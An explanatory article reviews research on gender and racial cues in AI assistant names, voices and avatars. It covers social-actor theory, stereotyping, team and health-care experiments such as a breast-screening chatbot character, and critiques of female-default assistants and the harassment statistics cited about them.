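# Gender and racial cues in AI assistant avatars: effects on users, stereotyping and biased treatment

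## What gender and racial cues are, and why people respond to them

AI assistants are programs, such as Siri, Alexa, ChatGPT and Gemini, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, typed or spoken. Banks, clinics, schools and employers also run their own. Software has no gender or race, but many assistants have a name, a voice or a face, and people often read these as signs that the assistant is a woman or a man, or that it belongs to a racial group. Designers and researchers disagree about whether such signs help or harm users, and about whether the stereotypes people attach to them carry over to real people.

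### One assistant in four versions

Suppose a bank releases its customer-service assistant in four versions, all of which use the same language model and give the same answers about overdrafts. The first version shows only a blue circle. The second shows the circle with the name "Emma" beside it. In the third, Emma speaks in a woman's voice. In the fourth, she appears as a photorealistic Black woman who faces the customer and moves her lips as she talks.

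An avatar is the face, figure or icon that represents an assistant on a screen or in virtual reality, so the circle and the lifelike woman are both avatars. The bank can change the assistant's name or voice without changing its avatar. A demographic cue is any feature that leads users to assign the assistant a gender or a race, such as a name, voice, face, skin colour, label or way of speaking. The circle has no such feature, although some customers will think of it as "he" or "she" anyway.

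Each added cue conveys more than gender. "Emma" suggests a woman and, to many customers, a rough age and ethnic background. The voice has an accent, and the face adds skin colour, hair, clothes and attractiveness. If customers trust the last version less than the circle, the bank cannot tell whether they reacted to the avatar's race, its gender or the presence of a face. To isolate race, the bank would have to compare this avatar with one of a white woman of the same age, with the same clothes and voice.

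A persona is the character that the maker tells an assistant to play, including both its appearance and the written instructions to the language model. The bank could instruct the model to answer as a cheerful young woman from Leeds and still show only the circle. Such instructions can change the wording of the answers, which a new picture alone does not, so a comparison of two personas may partly be a comparison of differently worded answers.

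These features encourage anthropomorphism, which means seeing a machine as human-like or designing it to seem so. *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023), a paper on manipulative interface design, lists three common kinds of cue: identity cues such as a name or a face, non-verbal cues such as a gendered voice or a pause as if for thought, and verbal cues such as human mannerisms in the replies.

Voice is the easiest cue to measure. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) gives an average pitch of 100 to 120 hertz for men's speech and 200 to 220 for women's, with pitches of roughly 145 to 165 being relatively ambiguous. The resonances of the vocal tract also differ, by a factor of about 1.15 to 1.2. But listeners do not always judge by acoustics. In a 2022 study that Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite, a fifth of participants labelled Alexa neutral or "different",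 despite its female name, character and default voice. Experimenters therefore need to check that participants read a cue as intended before drawing conclusions from it.

### What the main assistants present in late 2026

Most of the large general-purpose assistants show no human face. The Siri voice screen in iOS 27, Apple's current iPhone software, has a white orb at its centre, according to Engadget's *How to change Siri's voice*, and OpenAI chose an animated blue sphere for ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, as OODA Loop reported. Their gender cues come from the voice, though makers now tend not to label voices by gender. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* lists nine main voices with names such as Arbor, Juniper and Sol, and describes them by manner ("Composed and direct"). Users pick one before their first conversation. Google has labelled Gemini's voices by mood and pitch, such as "Bright" and "Higher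 voice", according to 9to5Google's *New Gemini Live voices rolling out, Android widget gets Neural Expressive icons*. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* tells Siri users to choose a "variation" and a voice, and mentions no gender.

An AI voice carries cues even without a label. OpenAI recorded human actors for its first five ChatGPT voices, so listeners hear the usual signs of the actor's sex, age and accent, whatever the voice is called in the menu.

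Amazon has kept closest to the older pattern. Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now lets you customize its personality* reports that Alexa+, the current version, has four masculine and four feminine voices. Amazon's *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses* lists an enhanced version of the original voice as "Feminine 2, relaxed", and Amazon's announcement of four new personality styles still refers to Alexa as "her". Google's search app also starts with a voice that Make Tech Easier describes as feminine.

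Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, lets users choose its name and create its avatar, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says the agent works "just like messaging another person". Microsoft (2025) introduced Mico, an optional non-human animated character that changes colour during voice conversations with its Copilot assistant. In August 2026, Microsoft began to remove Mico from those conversations and limit it to tutoring sessions, according to its *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*.

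The clearest exception among the big chatbots is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its companion feature launched with a red panda and Ani, a young anime woman designed to flirt, according to Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature*. Lifelike human avatars, with a visible race as well as a gender, are more typical of customer service and recruitment. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) report rapid adoption in both fields.

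### How assistants came to be female by default

Female machine voices are older than AI assistants. *Virtual Voices*, a chapter of the book *Artificial Women*, traces them through talking Barbie dolls and "Bitchin' Betty", the pilots' nickname for the cockpit warning voice in American military aircraft, to Alexa. In the 2010s, makers of voice assistants often wrote female characters to match the female voices. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) lists several examples: Alexa described itself as "female in character", an engineer on Google Assistant imagined "a young woman from Colorado", and Microsoft took the name Cortana from a female character in the Halo video games. The leading Korean assistants also had female default voices. About 70 per cent of voice assistants offered only a female voice, according to a 2019 survey that Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite.

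Companies give assistants female voices partly for commercial reasons. Star-Advertiser's *Seeking a choice of voices in conversational computing* reports that many people want a voice that sounds like a younger woman with no discernible accent, so a company that wants to sell speakers has a reason to supply one, even if its designers dislike the stereotype. The female default was not universal, though, and TechRadar's *iOS 14.5 gets rid of Siri's default voice* notes that Siri's default was male in some countries. Critics attacked the female default as sexist, and Apple dropped it in March 2021. From iOS 14.5, people who set up Siri in American English had to choose from two male and two female voices, The Conversation reported.

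### Computers as social actors

People's preferences for certain voices matter mostly because people seem to respond to a voice socially. The main reason to think so is a theory known as "computers are social actors," which holds that people apply social rules and stereotypes to machines that show even slight human cues. It grew out of experiments that Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, ran with several colleagues in the 1990s. They took a finding from social psychology about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and reran the experiment to see whether the finding still held.

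People who had worked with a computer rated it more kindly when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as people soften criticism they give face to face. Nass et al. cite this politeness finding as groundwork for their 1996 study of computers as teammates.

A year later, Nass, Moon and Green (1997) ran the experiment closest to the subject of avatars. They had a computer teach 40 participants about love and relationships and about computers and technology. A second computer then gave the tutor a largely positive evaluation. Both computers spoke in recorded male or female voices, and the researchers removed every other suggestion of gender. They tested three stereotypes and found that participants applied all of them. Participants rated the female-voiced tutor a better teacher of relationships and a worse teacher of technology than the male-voiced one. They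 found praise more convincing when it came from a male voice. They also judged a female-voiced evaluator less friendly than a male-voiced evaluator that used the same words.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, draw on the psychologist Ellen Langer to explain why people respond socially to machines. People practise social routines so often that a few familiar cues trigger them, and they then stop paying attention to information that should interrupt the routine, such as the fact that the speaker is a computer. In the original experiments, people responded socially to computers even while denying that computers deserved it. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, made the stronger claim that the effect applies to everyone and that "thinking will not make it go away".

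A rival explanation is that users have the programmer in mind and are polite, or sexist, towards that person. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested this by giving all participants the same interaction but telling some that they were dealing with a computer and others with its programmers. The two groups responded differently. If people always had the programmer in mind, the instruction should have made no difference, so the result favours the idea that people respond to the machine itself.

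The theory has less support for particular stereotypes. Jones and Zellou's *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* repeated the 1997 study with an app-style tutor, modern synthetic voices and 85 American participants. The tutor's accent changed people's responses, but its gender did not. This suggests that people can treat a machine socially without applying every stereotype they hold about people, or that some stereotypes have faded. It does not show that Nass and his colleagues were wrong, because the voices, participants and date all differed from the original.

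*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the early experiments typically involved a single session with a fixed-rule computer, whereas a present-day chatbot adapts to its user over many conversations. The 1990s experiments therefore cannot show whether longer acquaintance would strengthen social responses or give people enough information to drop the stereotype.

### Stereotypes and roles

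A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are like. Prejudice is an attitude, usually negative, towards the group, and discrimination is behaviour that excludes or holds back its members. Someone can hold a stereotype without acting on it, so a study of people's opinions about an avatar does not necessarily show how they will treat it.

Much of the research sorts stereotypes along two dimensions, warmth and competence, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues set out in 2002. Warmth is how friendly and helpful a person's intentions seem, and competence is how able the person seems to carry them out. People tend to see high-status groups as competent, and groups that do not compete with their own as warm. In this model, men are stereotyped as competent but not warm, and women as warm but not competent. Most avatar studies measure both dimensions, because an average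 "liking" score can hide a gain in one and a loss in the other.

Social role theory, which the psychologist Alice Eagly developed in the 1980s, offers an explanation for these beliefs. People see women more often in caring and supporting jobs and men more often in technical and powerful ones, and they conclude that each sex has the traits that suit its jobs. Roles can also make people think of a gender. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite an experiment in which children used higher voices when asked to speak like a nurse or a beautician and lower voices when asked to speak like a builder or a mechanic, although nobody had mentioned men or women. An assistant takes requests, keeps the diary and does not argue, and many people have learned to associate that role with women. Under this theory, a female voice feels natural for an assistant, but it should feel less natural if the same assistant starts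 giving engineering advice.

### One's own group

Social identity theory suggests that users may favour an assistant whose face or voice makes it seem part of their own group. Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist, showed that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary and the members have never met. Designers who rely on this tendency give users an assistant of their own gender or race, a practice called matching. In medicine, pairing patients with doctors in this way is called concordance.

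There is decent evidence that people can treat machines as members of their own group, but the effect depends on the conditions. Nass et al. told some participants that they and a computer were on the same team, and told others that their own result would depend on the computer's. The participants with the linked results saw the computer as more similar to themselves and were more open to its suggestions. The team label alone had no such effect. Lau and colleagues cite two newer studies. In one, people placed more trust in human-like AI agents from their own group. In the other, students who identified strongly with their age group found an older-sounding AI instructor more credible. There, the stereotype of an older professor seems to have outweighed similarity.

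### Broken expectations

Social role theory predicts that a bank's customers would rate Emma lower if she gave investment advice, a job that many people associate with men. Expectancy violations theory, which the communication researcher Judee Burgoon began to develop in the late 1970s, suggests the opposite is possible, because people judge behaviour against what they expected. Customers who expect little of Emma on investments and then get an excellent answer may rate her above a male-voiced assistant that gives the same answer, because they expected it from him. For the same reason, a poor answer may lower his rating more than hers.

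The two accounts may apply at different moments. Before the assistant has done anything, users have only the stereotype to go on. Once they have seen it perform well or badly, surprise can affect how they respond. Together, the two theories can explain almost any result after the fact, so explaining a result by violated expectations is much more persuasive when the experimenters measured those expectations before the conversation began.

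### How to read the experiments

Suppose the bank tests "Emma" against "James", two versions of its assistant that differ only in name and voice. It recruits 100 women and 100 men and randomly assigns each of them to one version. The customers then rate their trust in the assistant from 1 to 7. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, income and every other trait, so a difference in ratings larger than chance would produce must come from the name and voice. The figures below are invented.

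| Average trust (1 to 7) | Emma | James | Emma minus James |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (100) | 5.6 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| Men (100) | 4.4 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| Everyone (200) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Researchers call this a 2 by 2 design because it crosses two factors with two values each. The bottom row gives the main effect of the assistant's gender, which is the average difference across all participants. Here it is zero because the groups have opposite preferences that cancel out, so a bank that looked only at this average would wrongly conclude that the choice between Emma and James doesn't matter. This is an example of moderation, in which the effect of a cue changes in size or direction with something else, in this case the customer's gender. In the statistics it appears as an interaction, which is the difference between the two differences (0.8 minus −0.8, or 1.6 points).

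Researchers cannot randomly assign customers' gender, so if the women in the sample are also younger than the men, age may be the real moderator, and readers cannot tell this from the table.

Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. In a table like this one, with equal groups, the margin of error is twice as wide for the interaction as for the main effect, so the bank would need four times as many customers to estimate the interaction equally well. Many avatar studies recruit enough people to find an average difference, then also report how men and women differed. Those secondary findings deserve more caution.

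How people rate an assistant can differ from how they behave towards it, because they may hide a prejudice or be unaware of it. Behaviour includes whether a customer follows the advice, interrupts, insults the assistant or comes back. Lau and colleagues measured both ratings and behaviour. They put 215 people through a simulated job interview with an avatar that was Black or white and male or female, and gave everyone the same scripted rejection. They then grouped the results by whether the avatar matched the applicant's race, gender, both or neither. Trust ratings after the interview were high in all four groups, but webcam recordings showed that applicants looked more at the face of an interviewer of another race.

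The last thing to look for is effect size. A difference can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and still be too small to matter. The usual measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If the bank's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6, the effect size for the women's preference for Emma is 0.8 divided by 1.6, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Small studies can reliably detect only large effects. With 40 people split into two groups of 20, an experiment has a good chance of detecting a difference only if its true size is about 0.9 or more. A study that small is likely to overestimate any effect it does report.

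## The case for giving assistants a human identity

If people respond socially to a machine as soon as it has a name or a voice, designers can make good use of that response. Users may talk more freely to an assistant that seems like a person, return to it more often and follow more of its advice. Supporters of human identities expect the largest gains among people whom a standard design serves badly, such as patients who distrust hospitals or the only woman on a team. Some also hope that avatars in expert roles will weaken stereotypes about who can be an expert.

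Supporters can add that an assistant with a voice can't easily avoid having a gender. Hwang and Won (2024) left a neutral voice out of *The Sound of Support*, an experiment on voice agents in teams, because listeners tend to sort voices into male and female, and an ambiguous one might only give them extra work. In *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency*, Mohsenin and Munz (2024) report five studies with 3,684 adults, in which people rated products less favourably when the narrator's voice was gender-ambiguous than when it was clearly male or female. Mohsenin and Munz attribute this to unease, which they explain mainly by unfamiliarity. If they are right, the disadvantage may shrink as such voices become more common.

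### Why female agents feel more present

Social presence is the feeling of dealing with someone rather than something. Companies want it because it makes a conversation with software less like filling in a form. In *Why Female Virtual Conversational Agents Exhibit Greater Social Presence*, Nickel and Meyer (2025) examined why female agents seem to produce more of it. They started from the warmth and competence model and focused on two parts of warmth, sociability (how friendly someone seems) and morality (how honest and well-meaning they seem).

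The researchers ran one study with avatars and another with chatbots. In both, the agent's gender affected social presence indirectly, through sociability. Participants saw the female agent as more sociable, and agents that seemed more sociable also had more social presence. The researchers found no such effect through morality. The bank's customers may therefore find Emma friendlier than James and feel more strongly that somebody is there, without thinking her any more honest. The evidence that sociability increases social presence is weaker than the evidence that gender affects sociability, because researchers can choose an agent's gender but not how sociable each participant finds it.

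The result helps the case for human identities, since a female identity does seem to offer something users value. But it works through the stereotype that women are friendly, and Nickel and Meyer note that the habit of making agents female reinforces gender stereotypes. A company could accept that trade-off for an assistant whose main job is to be pleasant company, but it would need a different argument for one whose job is to give accurate information about mortgages.

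### A female voice for the only woman in the team

Hwang and Won offer a stronger kind of argument, because they looked for a benefit to people at a disadvantage. Earlier research on human teams had found that the only woman in a group tends to speak less and defer more to the men. The obvious remedy is to add another woman, but hiring and rearranging teams takes time and money. Hwang and Won asked whether a female-sounding AI teammate would have some of the same effect.

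The researchers recruited 178 people online and put them into 60 teams of three, half with two women and one man and half with two men and one woman. Each team met on Zoom and did two tasks. In one, they had ten minutes to think of ways to save water or energy. In the other, they had 15 minutes to decide which of five employees deserved promotion. An AI agent joined both tasks, with a female voice in one and a male voice in the other, in random order. It appeared as an abstract moving shape, had no name, and called itself a "teamwork agent". It read out the instructions, kept time, and contributed an idea or an argument after every three turns by the humans. The first author was actually playing recorded lines written by ChatGPT, so that both voices delivered the same script. All the participants believed they were dealing with an AI.

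The agent's gender had no significant effect on any measure across all participants, and matching its voice to the participant's gender made no significant difference on average. Effects appeared only when Hwang and Won analyzed women and men separately. Women who were the only woman on their team thought of more ideas when the agent sounded female, and produced more than women in mostly female teams did. They also rated the female-sounding agent highest. Men who were the only man on their team had no preference between the voices but produced the most ideas with the female one. Always matching the agent's gender to that of the outnumbered person would therefore have helped the women and held back the men.

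The paper is less consistent about how much people talked. According to its abstract, lone women spoke more when the agent was female, but in the detailed results they spoke less than other women with either voice. The choice of voice made little difference to how much they spoke, so the gain was only in ideas.

The finding about ideas also needs caution. Each of the 30 lone women did the brainstorming task once, so only about 15 heard each voice. The main analysis compared three situations: being in the majority, being alone with a matching voice, and being alone with the other voice. Some of the difference between men and women may therefore come from how they react to being outnumbered, whatever the agent sounds like. Hwang and Won say that the study may have had too few participants to detect small effects, that some of the effects were small, and that the benefit might not reappear in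 real workplaces.

Hwang and Won also found that women who reported severe marginalisation in the past, such as often feeling invisible or unheard in groups, produced about as many ideas in every condition. The voice therefore gave no measurable help to the women with the strongest claim to support. The researchers describe such agents as a temporary remedy and say that more balanced teams remain necessary.

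When asked, few participants said they cared about the agent's identity, and one explained that "after all, it is just an AI". This fits older findings that people respond socially to computers while denying that they do. Hwang and Won see this as an advantage because the support does not single anyone out. Hwang told The Debrief that the study had not shown any negative impact from gendered agents. But the researchers measured teamwork, workload and feelings of exclusion, not participants' beliefs about women, so they would not have detected a harmful effect on stereotypes.

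Taking gender cues away can help women too. In *Exploring how gender-anonymous voice avatars influence women's performance* (2024), women worked on computing problems in online groups with men who were secretly working for the researchers. The women spoke for longer and scored higher when software masked the men's voices, or everyone's, than when everyone used their natural voice. The women in these two experiments may have benefited from feeling less outnumbered, which a team could achieve by adding a female voice or hiding the male ones.

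### Avatars as experts

A female voice that keeps time for a meeting fits the stereotype of a secretary. Supporters of representation want to use the same technology to counter such stereotypes. If social role theory is right about where stereotypes come from, a user who regularly gets sound financial advice from an avatar of a Black woman has one more reason to associate Black women with financial expertise. An assistant can also appear in that role millions of times, which no individual adviser can do.

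The argument's weak point is its assumption that what users learn about an avatar will change what they believe about people. Users may learn that an assistant with a woman's face is good with money and conclude nothing about women, since they know the assistant is software. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure users' beliefs about real women before and after they used the assistant, not just their ratings of it.

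### The argument from medicine

The case is most developed in medicine, because doctors have studied matching patients and physicians by race for decades. Supporters reason that Black patients often have better experiences with Black doctors and that people respond to machines much as they respond to people, so a Black patient may do better with a chatbot that appears to be Black. Researchers have since cited a 2007 study of computer agents by Pratt and colleagues as evidence that users are more likely to change their behaviour after dealing with an agent that appears to share their ethnicity.

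The 2026 review *Exploring the role of racial/ethnic patient–physician concordance* found that seeing a doctor of the same race often goes with better communication, more trust and more satisfaction among Black patients. It found less consistent evidence that patients' health improves. Much of the research is observational, comparing patients who already had a doctor of their own race with patients who did not, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as where they live or how much choice of doctor they have.

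The evidence from mental health care is less encouraging. *A Review of Reviews Assessing Patient–Provider Racial and Ethnic Concordance* (2025) includes a 2005 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier studies of Black and white Americans who used mental health or addiction services. Matching clients with clinicians of their own race made no significant difference to whether they dropped out, how many sessions they attended or how well they were functioning at the end.

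Even where matching between people works, it may do so partly because of shared experience, which a chatbot lacks. A Black doctor may know from experience how hospitals treat Black patients, and may ask different questions or explain things differently as a result. Changing a chatbot's avatar without changing its script gives it only the appearance of that background. The case for matched chatbots therefore depends on how much of the benefit comes from the patient's first impression rather than from what the doctor does afterwards.

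Researchers at the University of Colorado took up the question in a 2023 paper in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to a university article, *Do Chatbot Avatars Prompt Bias in Health Care?* (Mason, 2023), the team became interested when health systems introduced symptom-checking chatbots during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers had surveyed more than 300 people about the chatbots and interviewed 30 others. They expected patients to react to a chatbot's apparent race, and wrote that "patient-chatbot concordance may be next". Mason notes that there was still little evidence for this.

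Matthew DeCamp, the physician who leads the work, and his team worry mainly about what would follow if an avatar's apparent identity did influence patients. They suggest treating the avatar as a nudge, a cheap design change that influences behaviour without removing any options, like putting the fruit near a cafeteria's entrance. Suppose patients tell a chatbot more about their drinking because it seems to be of their own race. That may lead to better care, but the hospital would have used their racial identity to get the information. DeCamp asks whether this would be too much influence over a person's health decisions. He adds that a nudge must leave patients free to choose and give them accurate information.

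A human-looking design can also mislead patients about what they are talking to. In the survey *Patient Perceptions of Chatbot Supervision in Health Care Settings* (2024), most respondents correctly thought the chatbot was a computer with nobody supervising it. Some did not, even though the chatbot had introduced itself as a "virtual assistant", and the likelihood of the mistake varied with education, race and ethnicity. Few people felt tricked, but a hospital that uses a familiar face to win the trust of wary patients has a particular duty to make clear that nobody is operating or supervising the chatbot.

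DeCamp sees more promise in letting patients pick the avatar, which he regards as a sign of respect and a better basis for trust. It also means that the hospital doesn't have to know or guess a patient's race, which language models can try to infer from the way a person writes. In *Voice and Choice*, Maxim, Cooks and colleagues (2025) offered 317 Black Americans aged 45 to 75 a choice of assistant for advice on bowel cancer screening. They could choose a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man, and the study found strong support for the Black woman.

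People may prefer an assistant without being any more likely to act on its advice. Maxim and colleagues ran two experiments on screening intentions, one with a white male assistant and one with a Black female assistant. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same assistant and only the voice varied, between a human recording and computer-generated speech. The experiments therefore could not show whether the assistant people preferred would persuade more people to get screened.

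A larger trial did compare matched and unmatched assistants, according to the review *Virtual Health Assistants in Preventive Cancer Care Communication* (2025). Krieger and colleagues tested a virtual assistant that encouraged 1,363 people to talk to their doctor about bowel cancer screening. Racial matching affected people's intention to get screened only when the assistant was static, not when it was animated. This may be because users can judge a still picture only by its appearance, but can also judge an animated assistant by how it moves and talks. If so, matching may matter less as avatars become more lifelike.

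### A breast-screening chatbot for Black women

Researchers at the University of Washington planned a chatbot that would explain mammograms by text message and book the appointment, and they took care to give it a familiar identity. Black women in the United States are more likely than white women to be diagnosed with breast cancer late and to die of it. In the university's own health system, 61.5 per cent of eligible Black women were up to date with screening, compared with 73.3 per cent of white women. The researchers worked with Bridgette Hempstead, who had led a support organisation for African American women with cancer for more than 25 years.

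*Leveraging human-centered design and causal pathway diagramming* (Marcotte, Langevin and colleagues, 2024) describes the first stage. Hempstead and a colleague interviewed 21 Black women, and 18 of the 20 they asked thought the chatbot would be useful for scheduling. The team then built a prototype and showed it to nine women in three focus groups. The women liked the chatbot's purpose but were suspicious of the character. One looked at the picture and wondered whether "she" knew what she was talking about.

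The prototype's name was "Sesi", which means "sister" in Sotho, a language of southern Africa. The name was meant to feel familiar, but the women objected that it confused African experience with Black American experience. One said that she and her friends had never been to Africa and could not relate to its cultures. But the women were glad and reassured to see people who looked like them, for example in a picture of a Black mammography technician.

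The team then ran a randomised experiment on the chatbot's character. *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* (Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues, 2026) reports on the answers of 494 Black women aged 40 to 74, who took part in late 2022. The new character was a Black woman called Ebony. Some participants saw her as a family doctor and others as a breast cancer survivor, and in each role she wrote either directly ("you", "now") or politely ("would you like to…?"). A fifth group saw the same information with no name, picture or first-person language. The women watched an animated recording of the opening messages, then rated their trust in the chatbot and how likely they were to use it to book a mammogram.

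| Version | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average intention to use (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No character | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Doctor, direct | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Doctor, polite | 3.73 | 3.84 |
| Survivor, direct | 3.68 | 3.36 |
| Survivor, polite | 3.68 | 3.58 |

The polite doctor had the highest average on both measures. The researchers had expected the direct style to do better, because older Black adults in earlier interviews had said they preferred it. But participants did not rate the two styles differently when asked how direct or polite the chatbot was, so it is unclear what the polite wording changed.

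These differences are small and uncertain. The overall tests across the five versions were not significant for trust or intention. In a direct comparison, the polite doctor did significantly better than the version with no character, by about 0.2 points on trust and 0.34 on intention, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations on each. But the researchers made several such comparisons, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

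The experiment was also slightly too small. Langevin and colleagues aimed for 80 per cent statistical power, the usual target, which required 535 women, but ended up with 76 per cent. At that power, the experiment would miss a real effect of the size they planned for about one time in four, so the results don't rule out a benefit from the doctor character.

All four characters were Black women, and nobody saw a white doctor with the same lines, so a bigger sample would not have shown whether racial matching works. The version without a character lacked a face, a name, a job and a personal tone, and any of these could explain the doctor's small lead. Some avatar experiments have found higher ratings for Black avatars than for white ones, so a clear preference for Ebony would not have proved that women liked her because she resembled them.

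The written comments are more informative than the scores. Many women welcomed the character, and one wrote "Finally someone with melanin features." A participant who saw the plain version suggested adding an African American avatar. Others found the character insulting, and one objected that not all women of colour have natural hair and big hooped earrings. Eleven women who saw the doctor and five who saw the survivor called the name "Ebony" stereotypical, patronising, inappropriate or offensive. Several women also found the survivor dishonest, since a chatbot cannot have had breast cancer or been saved by a mammogram.

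These objections arose even though a participant in an earlier focus group had suggested the name Ebony and Hempstead had chosen the picture. A name that seemed familiar to one woman could seem like a caricature to another, and a few advisers could not predict how hundreds of women would react. The objections were mainly to the cues that signalled race most strongly. One woman who was uncomfortable with "Dr. Ebony" said that a Black woman as the chatbot was fine, and that "Dr. Melissa" or "Dr. Joan" would have been just as effective.

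## The case against women's and racially marked identities

Critics of marked identities go further than the women who disliked the name "Ebony" and would rather most companies did not give assistants such identities. They argue that female helpers reinforce the association between women and service, that female agents attract sexual abuse and often respond meekly, and that companies profit from a caricature when they adopt a racial identity they do not have. These arguments are separate, so a designer could accept one and reject the others.

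### Female helpers

*I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a report UNESCO published with the EQUALS coalition, is the best-known statement of the first argument. The title was Siri's reply when a user called it a bitch. By April 2019 Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that", but EQUALS argued that the assistant was still just as submissive.

The argument applies even if users never insult the assistant, because it obeys every command, polite or rude. UNESCO argued that if the obedient voice is nearly always a woman's, it reinforces the belief that women are "subservient and tolerant of poor treatment" (quoted by TechCentral). Social role theory predicts the same effect. Critics add that a female assistant becomes the public face of the technology's mistakes. *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022) discusses this point after reporting that female systems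 outnumbered male ones in a count of 100.

In their 2020 book *The Smart Wife*, Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy object to the job given to assistants such as Alexa. According to *Real Harassment, Virtual Robots?* (Beatrys and Peruzzo, 2025), Strengers and Kennedy compare these assistants to the American housewife of the 1950s, who did the shopping, created a pleasant atmosphere and ran the home. They call this "wifework". If they are right, making assistants respond more firmly to insults would leave most of the problem in place.

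Thao Phan, whose 2019 article Beatrys and Peruzzo also discuss, thinks a domestic servant is the better comparison for an AI assistant. Middle-class women have often handed housework to migrants, working-class women and women of colour. In Phan's view, a machine that does the same work cheerfully makes servitude look like a pleasure.

Ramona Vijeyarasa, a law professor in Sydney, restated the case in a January 2026 essay on the UTS website. She contrasts Siri with IBM's Watson for Oncology, a 2015 system for doctors that she says had a male voice, and concludes that "women serve and men instruct". But in 2019 Siri used a male voice in Arabic, British English, Dutch and French, TechCentral reported. People using Siri in those languages gave orders to a male voice for years, so comparing their attitudes with those of Siri users elsewhere would be one way to test UNESCO's claim. UNESCO did not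 run such a test, and experiments are needed to find out whether obedient machines change how people see real women.

Defenders of female voices answer that users like them, and there is some support for this, at least where the voice fits the task. *How Can I Help You?*, by Pinelli, Sarda and Bry, reports two studies in which participants wanted a more masculine chatbot in stereotypically male situations and a more feminine one in stereotypically female situations. But critics would expect this preference from people who already hold the stereotype, and it doesn't show whether the voice does harm.

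### Where the harassment figures come from

UNESCO's evidence on sexual harassment was partly anecdotal. UNESCO quoted a writer for Microsoft's Cortana, who said that "a good chunk" of early enquiries were about the assistant's sex life, as The Hustle reported. Later critics have used percentages, and Vijeyarasa's essay brings together several that measure quite different things.

She cites a 2023 experiment in which 18 per cent of users' interactions with a female-embodied agent focused on sex, compared with 10 per cent for a male-embodied agent and 2 per cent for a non-gendered robot. She does not say how many people took part or how the researchers decided that an interaction was about sex. The percentages may come from an earlier line of research, since *Gender affordances of conversational agents* (Brahnam and De Angeli, 2012) made a similar comparison. It analysed the logs of nine chatbots: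 three with a male body on screen, three with a female body, a male and a female one without a body, and a robot.

Whatever their origin, these figures count topics of conversation. Some of that talk will have been jokes or curiosity, and a few persistent users could account for much of it. Users talked about sex nearly twice as much with the female agent as with the male one, but five times as much with the male agent as with the robot, so a body of either sex seems to encourage such talk. In the 2012 paper's highlights, De Angeli likewise reports that users become less inhibited with any agent that presents a gender. The comparison with the robot is weak, though, because it rests on a single robot whose script or audience may have differed from those of the other agents.

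Brahnam and De Angeli found that a chatbot's gender affected the style of the conversation more than its subject. Users directed more sexual attention and swear words at the female chatbots. This supports the critics' main claim, although the study used text chatbots from more than a decade ago.

Vijeyarasa cites a 2020 study for a second figure, that between 10 and 44 per cent of exchanges are abusive. *‘Alexa, I feel for you!’ Observers’ Empathetic Reactions towards a Conversational Agent* (2021) gives nearly the same range, 10 to about 40 per cent, and cites *Empathy Is All You Need* by Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020). But Chin, Molefi and Yi assigned 98 participants to insults, threats or swearing to test how an assistant should respond to abuse, so their own data cannot show how often people abuse an assistant unprompted. The range probably summarises earlier research.

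*Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities* (2018) cites a study in which more than 38 per cent of students abused a female teaching agent, even under supervision. This is probably *When sex, drugs, and violence enter the classroom* (Veletsianos, Scharber and Doering, 2008), which analysed conversations between such an agent and 59 adolescents. If so, the figure represents about 23 teenagers. It is the share of students who were abusive at some point, not the share of messages that were abusive, and the study had no male agent for comparison.

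The essay's highest figure for abuse is "up to 50%" of exchanges, from a 2025 study. The figure seems to come from Gupta and Chhabria (2026), in *Allusions of Dystopian Technocultures*. Their subject is AI in sex work and care work rather than the frequency of abuse.

The last figure is a company's own count. Vijeyarasa writes that the Brazilian bank Bradesco reported 95,000 sexually harassing messages to its female chatbot, BIA, in a single year. Beatrys and Peruzzo describe the messages more broadly, as offensive and sexually harassing, and attribute the count of about 95,000 in 2020 to the bank, which was promoting an anti-harassment campaign. They also report that BIA had handled more than 800 million interactions since 2016. If these were spread evenly over five years, 95,000 would be about 0.06 per cent of a year's traffic. The bank will have missed some abuse, but its count is large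 partly because BIA handles so many interactions.

Publicity can also inflate counts of offensive messages. In its entry for the Cannes Lions advertising awards, Bradesco reported 513,180 of them after the campaign, many presumably from people who wanted to see BIA's new answers.

Other companies' numbers have similar limits. Experience Magazine's *When users get mean these chatbots sass back* (2020) reports that users asked a chatbot from the finance company Cleo AI for a date about 2,000 times and for nude pictures more than 1,000 times. It also reports abuse, swearing or sex talk in about 30 per cent of messages to Mitsuku, a chatbot made for conversation. These figures don't show whether a male version of either chatbot would have received fewer such messages.

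*The Effect of Visual Gender on Abuse in Conversation with ECAs* comes closer to isolating the effect of gender by comparing female, male and androgynous versions of a character in a maths game. Students abused the female version most and the male version least. Together with the 2012 logs, this makes it fairly likely that a female appearance attracts more abuse than a male one.

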